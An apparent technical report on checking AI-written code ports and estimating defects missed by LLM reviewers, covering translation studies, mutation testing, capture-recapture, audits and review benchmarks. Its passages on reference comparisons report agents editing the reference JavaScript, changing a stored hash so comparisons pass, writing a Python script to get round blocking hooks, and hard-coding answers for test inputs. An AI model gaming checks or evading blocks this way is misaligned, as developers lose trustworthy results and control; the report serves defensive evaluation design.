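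Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a port needs an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the code well. His article relies on Sumner's published account and reports no tests of the port. Willison (2026) confirmed that the Claude Code program on his computer contains the Rust version of Bun, so the port is in wide use. None of these outside accounts includes a test of both versions on a large set of new inputs, although the old version is still available.

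### Checking the tests on broken code

Anthropic's guide recommends checking, before the port begins, that the tests pass on the original code and fail on deliberately broken code.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) covers 11 published systems that use LLMs to translate C into Rust. Hassnain ran each system's translations and the original C on generated inputs and compared all the output. The translations contained 160 defects, of which 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations, 81 of them without ever comparing the two programs on an input that exposes the defect.

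In one system, VERT, a mistake in the checking program kept it from ever reaching the line that compares the results. It passed a translation that computed n² instead of the hexagonal number n(2n − 1), giving 9 instead of 15 for n = 3. Running the check on a single broken translation would have revealed that it always passes, provided the translation gave wrong results on the inputs tested. The n² translation wouldn't have revealed this, because the check used only 0 and 1 as inputs, and the two formulas agree on both.

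A developer can also estimate what share of errors a test catches by measuring how often it fails when the code is deliberately changed. A program makes one small change at a time, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or adding one to a constant, and reruns the test after each. In the healing function, one change might replace the default of 0.5 with 0.25. If all the battles still match the reference, none of them depends on the default.

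Hassnain applied this method to the study's own tests. They caught 91% of the planted errors for one system but only about 20% for another, so the 160 defects are probably an undercount. The missed errors can also show developers where to add test inputs. In the system with the lowest rate, 619 of the 935 missed errors were in code that no test input had run. Small artificial changes may be easier or harder to catch than an agent's real mistakes, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how many real mistakes the tests would catch. Only one of the 34 translation systems that Hassnain surveyed had tested its check this way.

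An LLM helped Hassnain group and classify the defects, and a person checked only 12 of the cases. The results also describe research systems rather than the newest coding agents.

### How a reference comparison fails

Newer agents leave similar gaps. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 20 migrations of whole projects, such as rewriting a C library in Rust, using about 130,000 expected results recorded from the original programs. The agent actually replaced the old technology in 340 of 520 runs. Of these, 58% matched at least 99% of the expected results, but only 88 runs (26%) matched them all.

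Six other agents then had an hour each to look for remaining differences in those 88 ports. For each difference, the agent had to supply a test that passed on the original, failed on the port, and gave the same result three times. The agents found such a test for 60 of the 88. This kind of search complements random inputs well, because an agent can read the code and test its special cases, and requiring a working test filters out reports of faults that don't exist.

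**Inputs outside the tested range.** Even a large number of tests won't catch a bug in a case they all leave out. The paper on Syzygy, another of the systems in Hassnain's study, reported that the system's translation of a compression program had passed a million random inputs. Each input had at least ten characters. On an empty file, the C program writes a closing block, but the translation writes nothing.

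A comparison can also use the right inputs but leave out part of the output. A translation of the compression program bzip2 put 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file, so ordinary bzip2 can't open them. The system's check missed this because it ran a recovery tool on each file before decompressing it.

A faithful port includes the original's bugs. Bun's Zig code had an off-by-one error in a list of filenames, and the agents copied it. They also left a placeholder for the size of the list's storage blocks, which lowered the maximum from 8.4 million names to about 270,000. When real projects reached the new limit, the copied error crashed the program.

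Sometimes the port is more accurate than the original. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) reports a relative difference of up to 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ between a Fortran program and its Rust port. The Fortran code had computed some intermediate values in single precision, and once it used double precision, the results matched exactly. With a tolerance of one part in a million, which Hassnain used for some systems, the original comparison would have passed. In such cases, a developer has to decide whether compatibility or correctness matters more, and Kling put compatibility first.

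The original program may also have no correct output for some inputs. C leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as signed integer overflow, so two compilers may produce different results from the same code. Hassnain counted a difference only if the C program passed checks for undefined behaviour and gave the same result at several compiler settings.

An agent can make its code match the reference by changing the reference. In the Pokémon project, Claude sometimes edited the original JavaScript when that seemed to solve a problem. In the Nintendo 64 project, when Claude couldn't get a function to match, it changed the original game's stored hash, which the script used for comparison. Lewis had to revert all the work done after that change.

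Lewis now uses hooks, scripts that run before the agent acts, to block changes to the hash. The hooks have made such behaviour much less frequent, but Claude has found ways around other blocks, such as writing a Python program to edit a file it couldn't edit directly. It is safer to keep the reference and the expected results where the agent can't change them, and to let the harness run the comparison.

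Using separate agents to translate and validate code may also help. In *ReCodeAgent*, Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues divided the work this way because an agent that does both may weaken a test instead of correcting the code. Across 118 projects, an average of 86.5% of the tests passed. Without the validator, the pass rate fell by about 30 percentage points. The validator also wrote new tests and reported faults for repair, so the drop doesn't measure how often agents weaken tests.

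An agent that knows the test inputs can pass a comparison by writing code for just those inputs, as Claude did with its hacks for single battles. It can also keep the original program and call it from the new one, which will pass any comparison of behaviour. In Hong and colleagues' benchmark, 30 runs preserved the original's behaviour without completing the migration. The researchers therefore checked separately that the old technology was gone, and they kept the tests in a separate environment that the agent could not open.

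An agent needs the original source code to port it, so the developer can't hide everything. But the developer can withhold a set of seeds until the last repair is finished, then use them for one final comparison. Anyone who uses a reference to measure how well an agent reviews code by reading it must likewise have the agent record its verdict on each function before it sees any comparison results.

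## Estimating missed errors when there is no reference

A developer can estimate how many errors a review missed even without a reference implementation to compare against. The usual methods come from software inspection, wildlife counts and medical testing. Each depends on an assumption that LLM reviewers can easily break.

### Planted defects

Before the review, an evaluator inserts known errors into a copy of the code and records where they are. The share that the reviewer finds is an estimate of its recall, which the evaluator then applies to the real defects:

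recall ≈ planted defects found / planted defects

real defects in total ≈ real defects found / recall

Suppose the reviewer finds 35 of 50 planted defects, a recall of 70%. If it also finds 42 real defects, the code had about 42 / 0.7 = 60 real defects, and the reviewer missed about 18. Someone has to confirm the 42 first, because any false alarms among them inflate the estimate.

Fifty planted defects give only a rough estimate. Finding 35 of them gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 56% to 81%. That implies between 52 and 75 real defects in total, of which 10 to 33 could remain undetected.

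The method assumes that the reviewer finds planted and real defects equally often. If it finds 70% of the planted defects but only half of the real ones, the 42 real defects it found came from a total of 84. It therefore missed 42, while the method would estimate 18.

A program can also plant the errors. In mutation testing, it makes small changes to the code, as in Hassnain's check of the translation tests. The evaluator can give each changed version, or mutant, to a reviewer instead of a test suite. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so they contain no error to find. If five of the 50 planted changes are like this, the reviewer found 35 of 45 real errors, a recall of 78%.

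Mutants are often easier to catch than real bugs. In the circuit benchmark described earlier, reviewers missed 5.6% of the real bugs and 1.8% of the mutants on the same designs, and Mahmud found a difference in this direction for 10 of the 12 models. Relying on the mutants would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of about three. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of five models as code reviewers, reports a much larger gap, with an F1 score of 0.847 on a benchmark with synthetic bugs and 0.066 on real samples alone. The synthetic bugs had a median length of five lines and followed familiar patterns. F1 also depends on false alarms, so the gap in recall may be smaller or larger than these scores suggest.

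Planted defects can also be too hard. OpenAI used them to train and test CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs and explained each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also had to check that an LLM critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported more bugs that didn't exist.

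The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than bugs that contractors had caught in ordinary ChatGPT answers. The bugs contractors caught were probably easier to find than most, since a person had already found every one. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the planted bugs differ considerably from the errors LLMs make naturally.

An evaluator can make planted defects more realistic by changing how a model produces them. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) found that a model asked to insert a bug can make a small local change that has little to do with how bugs normally arise. Asking the model to reimplement existing code instead lets errors occur by accident. For a port, the evaluator could have a model translate some functions again and plant the versions that fail a trusted test. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark of faulty machine-learning code, rates planted bugs for realism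 from 1 to 5. The lowest score is for open sabotage justified by made-up comments, and the highest scores are for bugs that resemble honest mistakes. Measuring recall at each level would show whether the reviewer catches only the obvious bugs.

Planting too many defects in one place can lower the measured recall. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94.4% of the vulnerabilities when each C file contained one, and 62.2% when each contained three. Models tended to stop after reporting a few. If real defects are rare, the evaluator should spread the planted ones thinly. The reviewer must also not have access to the version history, which would show what changed.

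### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two code reviewers can play the part of the two catches. If the first finds n₁ defects, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both lists, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is

defects in total ≈ n₁·n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 defects and a second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, which suggests a recall of 50%. Since it found 30 defects, the code probably has about 60. The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different defects, so about 10 are missing from both.

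*Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying this estimator to software inspections. The reviewers don't need the same recall, and a script can add up the counts from all the functions. But false alarms have to be removed first. If each reviewer reported ten false alarms that the other didn't, the real counts would be 30 and 20, with 20 in common, and the estimate would fall from 60 to 30.

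The method also assumes that a defect found in one review is no more likely than any other defect to be found in the other review. This assumption fails when some defects are easier to find than others, even if the reviewers never communicate. Suppose the code has 50 easy defects, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, which each has a 20% chance of finding. Each reviewer finds about 50 defects, and about 34 of these are found by both because both find mostly easy ones. The estimate is then 50 × 50 / 34 ≈ 74 defects instead of 100.

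The formula makes the same error on measured results. For Song's pair of reviewers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, it estimates 102 defects when Song had planted 150. A person and a model overlap less, but still too much for the formula to be accurate. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from 1,000 known bugs in open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the code was merged. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The table compares the estimates with the known totals.

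| Reviewers | Known defects | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated to be missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration with easy and hard defects | 100 | 66 | 74 | 8 | 34 |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 150 | 85 | 102 | 17 | 65 |
| Human reviewers and Opus 5 | 1,000 | 821 | 903 | 82 | 179 |

In each row, the estimate leaves out more than half of the missed defects. Two runs of the same model would probably do worse. Song measured an average overlap of 52% between Opus reviews. At that overlap, two reviews that found 64 defects between them would give an estimated total of about 71.

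More reviewers make it possible to allow for differences in difficulty. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. One common estimator for this case, the jackknife, uses the number of defects that only one reviewer found:

defects in total ≈ different defects found + (defects found only once) × (t − 1) / t

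where t is the number of reviews. If five reviews find 60 defects and 20 of those appear in only one review, the estimate is 60 + 20 × 4/5 = 76. This formula allows for hard defects, but no formula based on overlap can count defects that none of the reviewers can recognise.

*Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a stopping rule based on capture-recapture. It treats each new batch of bug reports as another catch and ends testing when the estimated total equals the number already found. With similar LLM reviewers, that rule would end the review too early. The estimate is more useful as a rough lower limit, so an estimate of ten remaining defects means there are probably at least ten.

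### Random audits

In an audit, people draw a random sample of the functions that the agent approved and check them carefully. If a share q of the approved functions is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no wrong function is (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 300 approved functions contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate among all approved functions is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be less than 5%. A single error in the sample would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

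The same formula applies to a comparison with a reference. If 10,000 new random battles show no difference between a game and its port, then with 95% confidence at most about three in 10,000 battles of that kind would differ.

Even a 1% error rate would leave 100 wrong functions among 10,000 approved ones, and the audit doesn't show which ones they are. A sample of the same size covers a larger share of a smaller codebase, so the bound is tighter. If the agent approved only 1,000 functions and all 300 sampled functions pass the audit, then at most eight of the other 700 are wrong, at the same level of confidence.

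Audits are slow because each function needs a careful check. OpenAI's contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about 50 minutes to critique one answer. The table assumes that auditing one function takes the same time.

| Functions checked, with none wrong | Upper bound on the share that is wrong | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 25 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 83 hours |
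| 300 | 1.0% | 250 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 833 hours |

A small audit can reveal a serious problem but can't rule out a moderate one. Yang and colleagues checked 40 random tasks from their own benchmark and judged 37 valid. The 95% confidence interval for the share of valid tasks is 80.1% to 97.4%, so up to a fifth of the benchmark's tasks could be invalid.

The bound also assumes that the auditors recognise every wrong function in the sample. If they recognise only a share a of them, the real bound is

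upper bound ≈ 3 / (n·a)

If auditors find no errors in a sample of 300 functions, they can claim only that at most 2% of functions are wrong when they catch half of the wrong ones, or at most 4% when they catch a quarter.

Auditors can miss many errors. OpenAI had second raters recheck ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked flawless. Without help, they gave substantially lower ratings to 6% of the answers. When they could read a CriticGPT critique that reported a problem, they gave substantially lower ratings to 24%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second group contained only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Most of the tasks didn't involve code, and false critiques may have persuaded some raters. Still, the results suggest that an unaided person can approve an answer with a serious fault.

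Planted defects can measure the auditors' recall as well as the agent's. Someone mixes a few known errors into the sample without telling the auditors, and the share they catch estimates their recall, a. The auditors should not see the agent's reasons for approving a function, since these could lead them to the same mistake.

### Correcting for a reviewer's known error rates

If the evaluator already knows how often a reviewer makes each kind of mistake, the number of functions it flags is enough to estimate how many are wrong. Let p be the share of functions that are wrong, r the reviewer's recall and f the share of right functions that it flags. The share s of all functions that it flags is then

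s = p·r + (1 − p)·f

Solving for p gives

p = (s − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a reviewer with a recall of 90% and a false rejection rate of 10% flags 180 of 1,000 functions. Then the estimated share of wrong functions is p = (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, or about 100 functions. The reviewer found about 90 of them and missed about 10, and its other 90 or so flags are false alarms.

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to models that grade other models' output. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a group of items with verified labels.

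The correction becomes unstable when the reviewer is poor, because r − f is then small. For a reviewer with a recall of 60% and a false rejection rate of 40%, the difference is only 0.2. The formula then gives p = 10% if the reviewer flags 42% of the functions, 15% if it flags 43%, and an impossible −10% if it flags 38%. If a reviewer flags correct and incorrect functions equally often, its flags give no information about p, and the formula divides by zero.

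The estimate can be unstable when few functions are wrong, even with a good reviewer. In Mahmud's calibration test, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected two of 114 correct modules and had a recall of 96.5%. If Haiku flagged 30 of 1,000 functions, the formula would give an estimate of 13 wrong functions. If it had rejected three correct modules in the calibration test instead of two, the estimate would be 4, and if it had rejected only one, the estimate would be 22.

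Any report of the estimate should therefore include this uncertainty. For example, in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific paper review, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, and the researchers estimated its error rates from a calibration set of 164 pairs. They then recalculated the corrected result 10,000 times, resampling the papers and the error rates each time, and used the spread of the results as the confidence interval.

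They also had to assume that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs. That is doubtful in code review, because a model's error rates depend on the code it reviews. Error rates from a public benchmark may therefore give a badly wrong estimate for a particular codebase.

A random sample from the codebase itself avoids most of this problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses a method called PPI++, which starts from the share of errors that people find in such a sample and adjusts it using the model's verdicts:

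p ≈ share wrong in the sample + λ × (share flagged in all the code − share flagged in the sample)

Suppose people check 200 random functions and find that 10% are wrong. The model flagged 15% of those 200 but 18% of the whole codebase, so the sample probably had slightly fewer errors than average. With λ = 0.8, the estimate is 10% + 0.8 × 3% = 12.4%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the model is useless as a reviewer, λ should be close to zero, which keeps the estimate close to the human audit's 10%.

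### What benchmarks of review agents measure

A published benchmark saves developers from planting defects themselves, but its scores depend on which defects its makers know about. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) starts with bug fixes from SWE-bench. It uses the version history to find the pull request that introduced the faulty lines each fix corrected, and discards cases with more than one such pull request. A model then removes bugs that a reviewer couldn't reasonably have detected. This leaves 584 pull requests with one known defect each, including 174 in a verified subset.

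The agent reviews the pull request without knowing what the defect is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares each of the agent's comments with a description of the known defect and labels the comment a hit, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. Recall is the share of known defects with a hit, and precision is the share of all comments that are hits.

With GPT-5.2 in a single call, recall was 27.0% and precision 3.6%, although the judge rated 83.6% of the comments useful. The low precision comes mostly from the scoring. If a reviewer makes nine comments on a pull request and one identifies the known defect, its precision is 11%, even if the other eight describe real bugs that nobody has recorded. The usefulness rate doesn't solve this problem, because it counts a serious bug and a style suggestion equally.

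Unrecorded bugs are common. In *Active-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs without a bug report, human experts compared the valid bugs that agents found with the recorded ones. Only 9.6% of GPT-5.5's valid bugs had been recorded, compared with 48.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's. A score based only on recorded bugs would count about nine in ten of GPT-5.5's valid bugs as false alarms.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a later version of CR-Bench, drops precision and reports only how many known defects an agent detects and how many of its comments are useful. The best systems detected about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments counted as useful, so a reviewer can make useful comments and still miss most of the known defects.

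The new version also used three judges, and they often disagreed about which comments were useful. When GPT-5-mini wrote its comments in a single call, GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% of them useful and DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 36.6% useful. The detection rates based on their judgments of the same comments were much closer, at 25.9% and 23.0%. People also found the classification difficult. Three experts labelled 60 comments, and pairs of them agreed on between 48% and 75%.

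Having GPT-5.2 criticise and revise its review lowered the usefulness rate from 83.6% to 66.1% in the first version, but raised it from 81.7% to 89.5% in the second, which used the same judge model. The judge had new instructions to use the noise label more sparingly, which may explain part of the reversal, but the rate without revision hardly changed. Small differences in usefulness between agents are therefore weak evidence.

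Detection rates are much higher on CRBugBench, partly because the agents it tests are newer and can search the repository. The known bugs come from human review comments that led to a change and from fixes made after the code was merged. A finding counts as a match if at least two of three judge models classify it as one. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the known bugs in its five most serious findings, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6. Results were worse on another 800 tasks from private repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

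In Yang and colleagues' study, the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and reported something about it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both described behaviour that the code did not implement.

None of these benchmarks tests a long review in which an agent must give a verdict on every function. The table shows how much of this the closest ones cover.

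| Benchmark | Source of the known defects | What the agent reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench | Later bug fixes | One pull request |
| CRBugBench | Human review comments and later bug fixes | One pull request |
| PROBE | Bug fixes over the following 18 months | A small group of files in each of 740 passes |
| OverclaimBench | Planted defects | 100 to 519 files in one task |

PROBE (Paina et al.) comes closest in the amount of code, but it splits the work into separate passes, so its results can't show whether an agent gets worse as a session continues. OverclaimBench uses long sessions, but each task has at most four defects, too few to compare recall early and late in a review. In both benchmarks, the agent reports the problems it finds, so if it doesn't mention a function, it may have judged the function correct or never considered it. Neither benchmark measures what happens when the agent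 then repairs the code.
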